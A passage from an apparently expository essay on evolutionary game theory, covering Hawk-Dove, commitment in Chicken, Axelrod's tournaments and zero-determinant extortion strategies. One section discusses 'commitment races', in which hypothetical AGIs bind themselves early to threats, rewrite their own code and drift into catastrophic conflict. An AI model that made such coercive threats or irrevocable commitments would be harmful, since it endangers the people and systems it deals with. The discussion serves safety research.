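Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) concluded that such a difference will usually settle a contest without a serious fight, even if it has no bearing on who would win one. Fights still happen when the contestants are unsure about the difference, for example when each believes that it arrived first. By the same arithmetic, the opposite convention, in which the owner always gives way, is equally stable. The winner under either convention need not be the stronger, cleverer or more aggressive party. But the Bourgeois convention is stable only if injuries are serious enough. If an injury lowered a player's payoff by only 2, a Hawk would average 2.5 among Bourgeois players and would invade.

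### Hens and baboons

A breeder can determine whether aggression gives an animal an advantage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment with White Leghorn hens that began in 1982. Muir housed hens with the same father together in a cage, and either bred from the whole family or rejected it. A hen that laid well by attacking its cage-mates therefore had no advantage. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

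Muir's 1996 experiment had only one selected line, which he compared with unselected hens in one-bird cages. A more dramatic version has become popular. The introduction to *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), Prosocial World's interview with Muir, describes two parallel experiments. In one, Muir bred from the best layer in each cage of nine and produced hens so violent that only three in a cage survived. In the other, he bred from the best cages.

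Evidence about selection for individual output comes mainly from commercial hens. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a companion paper on behaviour, compared the selected hens with both unselected birds and a commercial strain. The Western Producer, a farming newspaper, reported 89% mortality in shared cages for a commercial line bred for individual production, against 20% for Muir's line, though the commercial line may have differed in other ways too. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) states that the hen research compared individual and group selection from the same base population, which is hard to reconcile with the 1996 design. The evidence that group selection reduces killing is therefore stronger than the evidence that individual selection increases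 it.

Peaceful animals bred this way can still be easy victims. In the interview, Muir says that a pig-breeding company used group selection and quickly improved the pigs' welfare. The company's new owners got rid of the pigs because, like Mice among Hawks, they lost fights when mixed with pigs from other lines.

*A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) describes a troop in Kenya that lost its most aggressive males to disease. In the early 1980s, some of the troop's males fought a neighbouring troop for food at a tourist lodge's rubbish pit. These males made up 46% of the troop's adult males and were more aggressive than the others, but did not rank higher on average. Between 1983 and 1986, tuberculosis from infected meat killed all of them and no other member of the troop.

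By 1993, every adult male in the troop had joined from elsewhere after the outbreak, but the calmer pattern persisted. Sapolsky and Share compared ten males observed between 1993 and 1996 with 31 from another troop and 19 from the same troop before the outbreak. The ten had a similar overall rate of aggression, but directed less of it at females and at males far below them in rank. Low-ranking males also no longer had raised levels of stress hormones.

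In the Hawk-Dove model, aggressive newcomers would do well in such a troop. The five newcomers the researchers followed attacked females at the usual rate at first, but resident females groomed them sooner than females in the comparison groups groomed newcomers. Sapolsky and Share think that this treatment, or watching how residents behaved, probably changed the newcomers. The troop had about two females per male, but published data from five other troops with similar ratios looked more like the comparison groups, so the ratio alone probably does not explain the calm.

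This evidence comes from one troop after one accident. Males still competed for rank, and nobody tested whether a persistent aggressor would have prospered. Sapolsky and Share warn that a male who took advantage of the others might destroy the pattern. Still, the milder treatment of females and low-ranking males outlasted the males who began it. Genes can't explain this, because the newcomers came from many surrounding troops. How far aggression spreads may therefore depend on how residents treat newcomers as well as on what newcomers bring with them.

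### From inherited habits to reasoning

The replicator equation can also describe learning. Suppose each player occasionally compares payoffs with another player chosen at random. If the other player did better, the first copies that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule produces the same equation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

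Greater sophistication needn't change the share of Hawks or raise players' payoffs. Hofbauer and Sigmund also describe a model in which players observe the whole population and switch to the best response. In Hawk-Dove, these players reach the same 40% share of Hawks and stay there, still earning 1.2 each.

All of these results assume that players meet at random. If a fifth of each individual's meetings are instead always with its own type and the rest are random, the share of Hawks falls from 40% to 15%, and everyone earns 1.76. If that fraction rises above two-sevenths, Hawks disappear. Muir and colleagues selected quail for body weight in cages of 16. Birds in one line lived with half-siblings, so a bird that harmed its cage-mates harmed others likely to carry the same genes. Birds in the other line lived with unrelated birds, and everything else was the same. Weight rose by 1.30 grams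 per round of selection among relatives and by 0.13 grams among unrelated birds.

Location can have a similar effect. Martin Nowak and Robert May put players of the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid where they met only their neighbours. Defectors took over when the score was 2.8 for exploiting a cooperator and 1.1 for mutual cooperation. When the score for exploitation was only 1.2, cooperators survived in clusters, although defecting was still the better choice in any single meeting.

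Other departures from random meetings favour aggression. If members of one population meet only members of another, the mixture of Hawks and Doves is no longer stable. Suppose 45% of one group and 35% of the other are Hawks. In the first group, Hawks earn 0.25 more than Doves because they meet fewer Hawks; in the second, they earn 0.25 less. The groups diverge until the first is all Hawks, who get 4 from every meeting, and the second is all Doves, who get 0. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the general result that an equilibrium between two populations is stable only if each side has a unique best response. In Hawk-Dove, this means one side always fights and the other always yields, even if both fight equally well. Phelps's peaceful animals survive because the aggressive ones belong to the same population and often meet each other. People and machines would be more like two populations if each dealt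 mainly with the other.

The equation also assumes the population is so large that no player can affect the average alone. This doesn't hold when the players are a few powerful states or firms. The equation assumes that all players fight equally well, too, but a side that rarely loses suffers less from its aggression.

Finally, the model assumes that players can't recognise each other. In a population with 40% Hawks, an individual who could tell the types apart would yield to Hawks and fight Doves, averaging 2.4, twice what everyone else earns. Animals can learn about rivals by watching them fight, and *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) extends Hawk-Dove to include such bystanders. If bystanders yield to known winners, a victory is worth more than the immediate prize, so contestants have more reason to fight.

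Being recognised can also help Hawks. If everyone else could identify them and gave way, they would get 4 from every such meeting. Maynard Smith and Price noted that animals would then benefit from feigning uncontrollable rage, until others learned to challenge it. A sign of real recklessness that an animal couldn't fake would be more useful. They suggested that male elephants have such a sign. During periods called musth, a dark fluid runs down the elephant's face and he becomes so dangerous that other elephants avoid him. He may keep a higher rank for some time afterwards.

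## Commitment and threats: when the less flexible player gets more

An elephant in musth gets his way because other elephants can see that he won't back down. People can deliberately put themselves in the same position by making a commitment, a visible act that removes or penalises some of their own later options. An army that burns the bridge behind it, for example, cannot retreat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that negotiators often gain by limiting their own options.

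### The driver who cannot swerve

Suppose Ann and Bob are playing Chicken, with the payoffs from the Hawk-Dove table. Ann speeds up until she can no longer stop, and Bob can see it. He gets 0 if he swerves and −3 if he doesn't, so if he is rational, he swerves and Ann gets 4. If neither could commit and both chose at random in the equilibrium proportions, driving straight 40% of the time, each would average 1.2. Compared with that, Ann gains 2.8 by making herself unable to stop, and Bob loses 1.2 even though he has the same options as before.

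The same thing happens when people haggle. Any price between the least a seller will accept and the most a buyer will pay is better for both than no sale, so each would rather give way than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. Intelligence, money and physical strength don't determine the price, and Schelling thought they were often a disadvantage. In one of his examples, a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

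Ann's method works only if Bob sees her commitment and believes it, she can't undo it, and she makes it before Bob makes one of his own. If she disables her brakes in secret, she loses the ability to stop and gains nothing, because Bob doesn't know she has done it.

Bob may swerve even if he isn't certain that Ann can't stop. Suppose he puts the probability that she can't stop at *p* and expects her to swerve otherwise. Driving straight gives him 4 − 7*p* on average and swerving gives him 2 − 2*p*, so he swerves once *p* exceeds 40%. A good bluff can therefore work. But true claims are usually easier to prove than false ones, so Schelling advises anyone who wants to be believed to make the claim true.

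He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes a legally binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, so a seller who sees the contract can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller can get around this by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, in which case the third party gets nothing.

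When both sides can commit, it matters who commits first. Schelling describes a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first makes an offer in those words gets the best terms the other can accept. If a buyer and seller bargain by post, each may sign a binding demand before the other's letter arrives, and no sale takes place. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because nothing the other side writes can deter him from committing.

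Many threats work only if the person making them is committed to carrying them out. A union that threatens a long strike over a few cents would hurt itself by striking, and would have no reason to strike once the threat had failed. If the threat works, the union doesn't have to strike and loses nothing. Carrying out a threat doesn't have to hurt the victim more than the person who made it, since the owner of a new car can threaten to ram an old one despite having more to lose.

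Potential victims can use the same logic. A secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they can't prove how they voted, and Schelling saw similar sense in an old English law that made paying off pirates a serious crime. Being too obstinate or too ignorant to respond to threats also helps, but only if the other side knows this before committing itself, because otherwise both sides suffer.

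Commitment can also help both parties. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who unconditionally promises to cooperate gets 0 against a selfish partner, and a commitment to defect changes nothing. But both players get 3 if each makes a binding promise to cooperate on condition that the other makes the same promise. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money.

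### When committing pays

Suppose each driver has to decide whether to commit without knowing what the other has done, as with the crossing letters. If the other has committed with probability *q*, committing gives 4 with probability 1 − *q* and −3 with probability *q*, an average of 4 − 7*q*. A driver who waits will swerve and get 0 if the other has committed. Otherwise they both play as usual, for an average of 1.2 each, so waiting gives an average of 1.2(1 − *q*). Committing is better only if *q* is below 2.8/5.8, or about 48%.

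That threshold falls quickly as the crash gets worse. If an injury subtracted 100 instead of 10, each driver would get −48 from a crash and 1.92 on average without commitments. Committing would then help a driver only if *q* were below about 4%.

If both drivers have the same opportunity and behave alike, then in equilibrium each commits 48% of the time and averages 0.62, about half of what they would get if neither could commit. In 23% of their meetings, both commit and crash.

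A reputation can commit a player to driving straight, much as a broken steering wheel does. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024), a set of lecture slides, describes a standard result about a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived opponents. If she always takes the same action, later opponents come to expect it and give their best response. The more patient she is, the closer her average score comes to what she would get from a binding commitment, which is 4 in Chicken. She may lose many points while building the reputation. If her first ten opponents also drive straight, she loses 30 points, and she then needs 15 meetings with opponents who swerve before she catches up with someone who averages 1.2 throughout.

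### Opponents who only adapt

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) tested stubbornness on learning programs. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. They usually took the action with the highest estimate, but one time in ten they chose at random. One learner had no memory of earlier rounds, and the other remembered its own last action.

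Littman and Stone matched them against two strategies that never learn. Bully works out which action would give it the highest payoff if the opponent gave its best response, then plays that action forever. Godfather picks an outcome that gives both players more than they can secure on their own, and plays its part as long as the opponent did so in the previous round. Otherwise it carries out its threat and plays whatever limits the opponent to the amount that the opponent can secure alone.

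Their version of Chicken was milder than the one above. Both players get 3 if they both swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. The Prisoner's Dilemma had the usual payoffs. Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, and the table gives the average payoff to Bully or Godfather over the last 5,000.

| | Chicken, learner without memory | Chicken, learner with memory | Prisoner's Dilemma, learner without memory | Prisoner's Dilemma, learner with memory |
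|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 3.38 | 3.37 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Godfather | 2.85 | 2.95 | 1.38 | 2.95 |

In Chicken, Bully got nearly the maximum. It never swerved, so the learners learned to swerve and got about 1.5 a round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bully always defects, so the learners defected too. Godfather did far better than Bully in that game, but only with the learner that could remember its own last action. The other learner couldn't connect a punishment with the action that triggered it, so the threat had little effect on it and it missed most of the benefits of the offer.

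Littman and Stone conclude that Chicken gives players "an incentive to act stupid". Two smart learners would each delay learning as long as possible, hoping the other would adapt first. Two Bullies would crash in every round and get 1 each, while two Godfathers would get 3 each. Bully therefore does well only against opponents who give way. The same is true of the subtler extortion strategies that theorists found later.

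### Biases that pay

A known character trait can also serve as a commitment. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) considers players whose altruism, spite, overconfidence or other bias leads them to maximize something other than their real payoff. The players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as prices or quantities. In almost every such game, and for almost every family of biases, some degree of the bias increases the player's real payoff. So if types with higher real payoffs become more common, the population will not end up consisting only of players who maximize their real payoffs.

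The proof separates two effects of a bias, which distorts the player's own choice and changes what others do in response. When the bias is small, the distortion barely lowers the player's payoff, because a choice close to the best one does almost as well. The change in others' behaviour usually matters more, and it benefits the player if the bias is in the right direction.

For example, suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both maximize profit, each produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one firm's manager always overestimates the price by 3. If the rival knows this, the overconfident firm produces 6 and earns 18, while the rival cuts back to 3 and earns 9. If the rival doesn't know and still produces 4, the overconfident firm produces 5.5 and earns only 13.75.

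The general proof assumes that players can observe each other's biases perfectly. Heifetz and colleagues also give an example in which players observe these biases with some error, and the population still doesn't converge on payoff maximization. They could not extend this result to games in general, because imperfect observation typically creates too many equilibria to say which one the players would reach.

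Under the theorem, whether a ruthless bias helps depends on the game. Where a little altruism helps, a little spite generally hurts, and vice versa. The overconfident firm gains because its expansion leads its rival to produce less. If the firms set prices instead, a known reluctance to undercut can be more profitable, because it leads the rival to charge more.

Selection for a bias can also leave the population worse off. If both firms can become overconfident, neither gains from a further change once each overestimates the price by 2.4, and each then earns 11.52 instead of 16. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes an objection to such outcomes, which is that newcomers could behave like the old type when they meet it and cooperate when they meet each other. In the example, two newcomers could each produce 3 units and earn 18. But they would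 have to follow a more complicated rule, and the paper suggests that the costs of learning and executing it may be important to what evolves.

### Simplicity and ruthlessness

Ann beats Bob because only he can still swerve. Phelps took the driver who can't swerve as evidence that "stupid can beat smart," but a simple mind helps only by making inflexibility more believable, and even clever people can do that in other ways. According to Schelling, American diplomats can hold firm when a law limits what they may concede and Congress won't meet in time to change it.

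Being ready to carry out costly threats is a separate advantage, and it does favour ruthlessness. A player who cares about others will take fewer risks with other people's safety. Suppose a driver values each point the other driver gets at half a point of her own, and that play without commitments still averages 1.2 points each. She would commit only if the chance that the other driver had already committed were below about 25%, compared with 48% for a driver who cares only about herself. Anyone who knows this has more reason to commit against her.

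Ruthlessness alone doesn't make a threat credible, however. A ruthless player harms others when it benefits from doing so, and it usually gains nothing by carrying out a threat that has already failed. An opponent who understands this can refuse and expect no punishment. Vengeful people don't have this problem, and Schelling suspected that only they could convincingly use a desire for revenge as a threat. A player who is ruthless but not vengeful needs a way to bind itself to the threat or a reputation to protect.

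A mild player with the same device can make equally believable threats. In Littman and Stone's version of Chicken, the Godfather strategy is meant only to get both players to swerve. If the opponent drives straight, Godfather punishes it by doing the same, even though this gives Godfather a payoff of 1 instead of 1.5. Capability can reduce how much a player loses by punishing. Cooper, Lee and colleagues show how to compute a punishment that deters the other player while lowering the punisher's own payoff as little as possible.

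### When the capable player commits too

Clever players can make binding commitments too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, might be better at this than people. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, but an AGI might do it by altering its own code. Others might also find its commitments easier to verify. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, suggests in a 2026 research agenda that an AI could appoint subordinate agents and bind them to instructions that others can audit.

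If so, capability would help in Chicken after all, and Phelps's example would apply only to clever players who cannot commit. But a system that can rewrite its code may be able to rewrite it again, and the other side has to be sure that the program it inspected is the one making the decisions. Schelling stressed that the means of commitment depend on laws and institutions and are rarely equal. In his "cross my heart" example, if only one party belongs to the group whose oaths everybody trusts, that party wins. Nobody knows whether people or machines would have that advantage when bargaining with each other.

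### Refusing to give in

A capable player could also try to make threats unprofitable. The simplest policy is never to give in, but then Bob loses 3 points whenever the other driver really can't stop. He loses less on average if he sometimes swerves, but rarely enough that a driver who knows his policy gains nothing by committing. If he swerves 70% of the time against a committed driver, she averages 1.9, slightly less than the 2 she would get if both swerved, and he averages −0.9. If her alternative is only the usual 1.2, he can swerve at most 60% of the time, and he averages −1.2.

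DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, thinks that such policies solve less than they seem to. They work if the other driver takes them into account. But Bob chose his policy without regard to the other driver's, so that she couldn't exploit him, and she may have done the same. CLR similarly argues that threatening someone known to resist may be irrational, but a person who committed to the threat earlier may have thought it worthwhile because they expected an opponent more likely to give in.

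One suggested remedy is to be "updateless", or to act on the policy one would have chosen before learning the details of the situation. An updateless agent won't give way just because it has learned of the other's demand. According to DiGiovanni, two such agents are therefore back in a game of Chicken in which both choose at once. They would be safe if all highly capable agents reasoned their way to the same fair demand. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect this, because agents may have learned from different opponents and may expect different things from the next one.

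He is much more hopeful about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to rely on each other. If they can read each other's code, each can run a program that cooperates when the other's program is identical and defects otherwise. In Chicken, the players disagree about which good outcome to choose, and greater capability doesn't obviously remove that disagreement.

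### Commitment races

Once everyone understands the advantage of committing first, each player has a reason to hurry. Each also has a reason not to find out what the others have done, because a rational driver swerves on seeing that the other driver can't stop. Kokotajlo worries that AGIs may therefore bind themselves early, while they still know little. In his example, two AGIs resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, their incompatible ideas of fairness lock them into all-out war. In CLR's version, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each learns of the other's demand too late.

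Kokotajlo presents this as a danger worth preparing for, not as the likely outcome. He answers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today by arguing that an AGI could make more drastic threats and might be harder to retaliate against. It might also care less about its reputation if it didn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more partners will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But an agent that is confident the other will back down, or that doesn't much mind fighting, may still think an unfair demand is worth the risk.

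Proposed solutions have had mixed results. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, proposed a method that relies on each side committing before it simulates the other. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the method would prevent disaster when the two sides' demands overlap slightly.

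Another approach is to make the collision less harmful without changing the demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents negotiate that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they were going to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards. But making conflict less harmful may encourage agents to demand more. Suppose the drivers in Chicken arrange to lose 1 point each instead of 3 when both commit and crash. If both still commit 48% of the time, their average rises from 0.62 to 1.09. But committing is now better than swerving as long as the chance that the other has committed is below 74%, and if both adjust to this, their average falls to 0.32. Each would therefore want assurance that the arrangement won't lead the other to commit more often. CLR lists the exact requirements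 for that assurance as an open question.

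## Extortion and generosity in repeated games

Two people who expect to meet again can influence each other without a binding commitment, because each can make their future behaviour depend on what the other does now. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes cooperation possible between selfish players, but it also allows a kind of exploitation that doesn't exist in a single round.

### What repetition makes possible

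Suppose Ann and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, and after every round there is some chance of another. Both cooperate until someone defects, and from then on both defect. The first player to defect gains 2 points immediately, getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 points in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3. If the chance of another round is always one half, there will be one more round on average, so the gain and the loss cancel out. If the chance is higher, even a player who cares nothing for the other does better by cooperating.

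The threat of punishment can't sustain cooperation if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect then. They therefore have nothing to lose by defecting in the second-to-last round, and so on back to the start. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, but that cooperative solutions become feasible if the players can't tell how long the game will last.

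According to the folk theorem, if the players give enough weight to future rounds, an equilibrium can sustain almost any pair of average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than they could secure alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that amount is 1.

According to *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, the folk theorem holds that repetition can establish cooperation through reciprocal strategies. But it also allows very unequal arrangements. Suppose Bob cooperates in every round and Ann defects in every second one, and each will defect forever if the other departs from this pattern. Ann averages 4 and Bob 1.5. If Bob is patient enough, he will accept this, because permanent mutual defection would give him only 1 per round. Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore creates some of the same trouble as Chicken, because there are many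 equilibria and the players disagree about which is best.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Axelrod ranked the programs by their total points.

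The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It can never outscore a partner, because it defects alone only after the partner has defected alone, so at any point in a match it is either level with its partner or 5 points behind.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-examined the scores from this tournament. Tit for Tat averaged 504 points a match without winning any. The program with the most wins outscored 12 of its 14 opponents but finished in the bottom five on points. Across all the programs, rankings by wins and by points were almost unrelated.

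The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. They scored about 600 points, or 3 a round, in every match with each other. The best of the others averaged only 401. Two programs from the bottom seven largely determined the ranking of the nice ones. Tit for Tat scored 597 points against each, while the third-placed program scored 433 against one and 158 against the other.

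Tit for Tat came first partly because of the tournament's format and the programs it faced. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for Tat won only 11% of these two-stage tournaments, while the program that had originally come second won 30%. The success of nice programs as a group was much more robust, since the eight of them together won 99.7% of the tournaments.

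Axelrod published his results and held a second tournament with 63 programs, which did not know how long their matches would last. Tit for Tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to run and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random choices. Tit for Tat won 63% of the repetitions. A more elaborate version of it, which tries to break out of cycles of retaliation and defects against opponents that seem random or hostile, won 31%.

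The field was friendly, with programs cooperating 75% of the time. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed their programs to cooperate with Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat did worse in harsher conditions. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, a single error can lead two Tit for Tat players to retaliate in turn, and each then averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Knight and colleagues found that Tit for Tat fell out of the top ten at that error rate. In a field of 272 strategies without errors, it was not among the top 16.

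### A rule that fixes the other player's share

For thirty years, the usual lesson from these tournaments was that players benefit from being fair. Then Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of simple rules that can guarantee their user a larger share than the other player. One of these rules, which looks only at the last round, works as follows for Ann.

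| What happened in the last round | Chance that Ann cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only Ann cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

A player's surplus is the amount by which their average score exceeds 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Over a long match, this rule makes Ann's surplus three times Bob's, whatever Bob does.

To see why, let *a* be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, *b* the share in which only Ann does and *c* the share in which only Bob does. Over a long match, Ann must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back, give or take one. She stops cooperating after 2/13 of the rounds in which both cooperated and half of those in which only she did. She starts again after 7/26 of the rounds in which only Bob cooperated. So (2/13)*a* + (1/2)*b* = (7/26)*c*, which simplifies to

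4*a* + 13*b* = 7*c*.

Mutual cooperation adds 2 to each player's surplus. A lone defector gains 4, and a lone cooperator loses 1. Ann's surplus is therefore 2*a* − *b* + 4*c*, and Bob's is 2*a* + 4*b* − *c*. Subtracting three times Bob's surplus from Ann's gives −4*a* − 13*b* + 7*c*, which is zero by the equation above.

This argument adapts a proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013). Press and Dyson's proof used determinants, which are quantities from matrix algebra. They called the whole family "zero-determinant" strategies because each makes a certain determinant equal zero. The argument assumes nothing about Bob, so remembering more of the match than Ann does doesn't help him.

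The number 3 is the *extortion factor*. The table gives the average scores that follow from Ann's rule in a long match.

| Bob's strategy | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 |
| The same rule as Ann's | 1 | 1 |

Bob does best by always cooperating, although Ann then defects in 4 rounds out of 11. Two extortioners score only 1 each, since each one's surplus over 1 would have to be three times the other's. Tit for Tat is also a zero-determinant strategy, with a factor of 1, so it forces equal scores. Against Ann, it leaves both players with 1, the only equal score that also satisfies her rule.

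If Ann chooses a factor of 2 instead, she gets at most 3.5 and a cooperative Bob gets 2.25. With a factor of 5, they get 3.94 and 1.59. As the factor grows, her best possible score approaches 4.33 and his falls towards 1, so he has less reason to cooperate.

Other zero-determinant strategies fix Bob's score. If Ann cooperates with probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 in the same four situations, Bob averages 2 whatever he does. This is control in the sense defined at the start. But Ann can set Bob's score only between 1 and 3, and Press and Dyson proved that she can't set her own. With the strategy above, she gets 3.67 if Bob always cooperates and 0.75 if he always defects.

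### When the victim pushes back

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy to raise its own score, without considering that Ann might change hers in response. If Bob plays this way, each improvement he makes raises Ann's surplus by three times as much as his own. In Press and Dyson's simulations with an extortion factor of 5, a learner that improved in small steps always ended up cooperating fully, but they didn't prove that this always happens.

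Such a player may be extremely good at finding the strategy that gives it the highest payoff. When Bob plays Ann, that skill leads him to the outcome she wants. She doesn't have to watch him, and Press and Dyson suggest that she leave her rule running and "go to lunch".

The other kind of opponent has a theory of mind. Bob realises that Ann chose her rule and may change it. If he always defects, he loses 0.91 points a round and Ann loses 2.73, and he may hope that this will make her lower her demand. The two are then playing an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If Ann sees that Bob keeps defecting, she might reduce the factor, perhaps to a fair 1.

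Bob's resistance is useless if Ann really has gone to lunch, because she is then like the driver who can't stop, and he can only choose between a small surplus and none. Capability helps Ann in a different way here, by letting her judge whether Bob is merely adapting or is waiting for her to give in. If he is waiting, she could lose a great deal by keeping her demand fixed.

If both players know about these strategies, they have a better option, which Press describes in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. They can agree to a treaty in which each player uses the kind of rule that fixes the other's score, and sets it at 3. Neither can gain by cheating, since neither affects their own score. If one cheats anyway, the other can lower the cheat's score by the same amount for the same length of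 time.

### Winning matches and scoring points

In the same discussion, the writer William Poundstone concluded that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". By July 2012, such reactions had led Mike Shulman to complain of hype and misinterpretation in a blog post, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In Press and Dyson's title, "dominate" means outscoring one opponent, which Axelrod's winner had never done.

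Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin soon ran a tournament like Axelrod's that included the new strategies. One of these, Extort-2, gets a surplus twice as large as its partner's. Its generous counterpart, ZDGTFT-2, accepts a shortfall twice as large as its partner's whenever the players fall short of 3 points a round. ZDGTFT-2 scored best but won few matches, while Extort-2 won many matches and scored badly.

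*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) reports the same reversal among 204 strategies in matches of 2,000 rounds.

| Strategy | Points per round | Rank by points | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained strategy | 2.94 | 1 | 23% |
| ZDGTFT-2 | 2.72 | 31 | 0% |
| Tit for Tat | 2.64 | 69 | 0% |
| Extort-2 | 1.82 | 200 | 85% |
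| Always defect | 1.81 | 203 | 93% |

Extort-2 scored badly because many opponents wouldn't cooperate with it, and it spent 65% of its rounds in mutual defection.

The top strategies complicate the case for generosity because they cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weak ones. Their designers had used computers to search for the highest-scoring strategies. These strategies remember more than one round, which lets them distinguish between opponents in a way that a rule based only on the last round cannot. In this tournament, ruthlessness raised a strategy's score when the strategy could identify which opponents to exploit.

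How well extortion scored depended on how many easily exploited strategies the organisers included. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in all settings. Axelrod recommended simplicity and a lack of envy. According to a summary by Knight, Campbell and colleagues, the 2024 study's authors think a player should be a little envious, may be clever and should adapt to how cooperative the others are.

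### Extortion in a population

Dyson concluded from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament that the strategy with the best score was the worst for evolution, because it won so few matches. But in the evolutionary models described earlier, a type spreads if its average score is higher than the others', whether or not it wins matches. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, two founders of the field, pointed out in the Edge discussion that a successful extortioner will increasingly meet others like itself. They also objected to the term "evolutionary opponent", because an individual can adapt but only a population can evolve.

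Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, worked out an example in which the rule that holds its opponent to 2 points a round plays Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. The controlling rule wins every match, by about 2.45 to 2. But two players using the controlling rule get only 2 each, while two Pavlov players get 3 each. Pavlov therefore has the higher average in any mixture of the two and drives the controlling rule to extinction.

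Extortion strategies do even worse, because they receive a payoff of only 1 against each other. Adami and Hintze showed that no extortion strategy with a finite factor is evolutionarily stable.

Generous strategies do much better than extortionate ones. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) simulated populations in which individuals tended to copy higher-scoring strategies and new strategies occasionally appeared at random. Except in very small populations, generous zero-determinant strategies could replace extortionate ones and resist replacement by any other strategy. Populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust of these generous strategies than expected by chance.

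Those strategies were only moderately generous. In a large population, a robust one accepts a shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff that is less than twice its partner's. A defector still outscores it, but earns less than it would by cooperating. In these populations, generous strategies displace strategies that outscore their partners, even though they never do so themselves.

Extortion can still succeed in some populations, such as very small ones, where individuals rarely or never meet their own kind. With only two players, each meets only the other, so whoever outscores the other also has the higher total. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that an extortioner loses to Pavlov in direct competition once the population exceeds the extortion factor plus 1 (4 for Ann's rule). When players could use any rule based on the last round, evolution stopped favouring extortion at a population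 of about ten.

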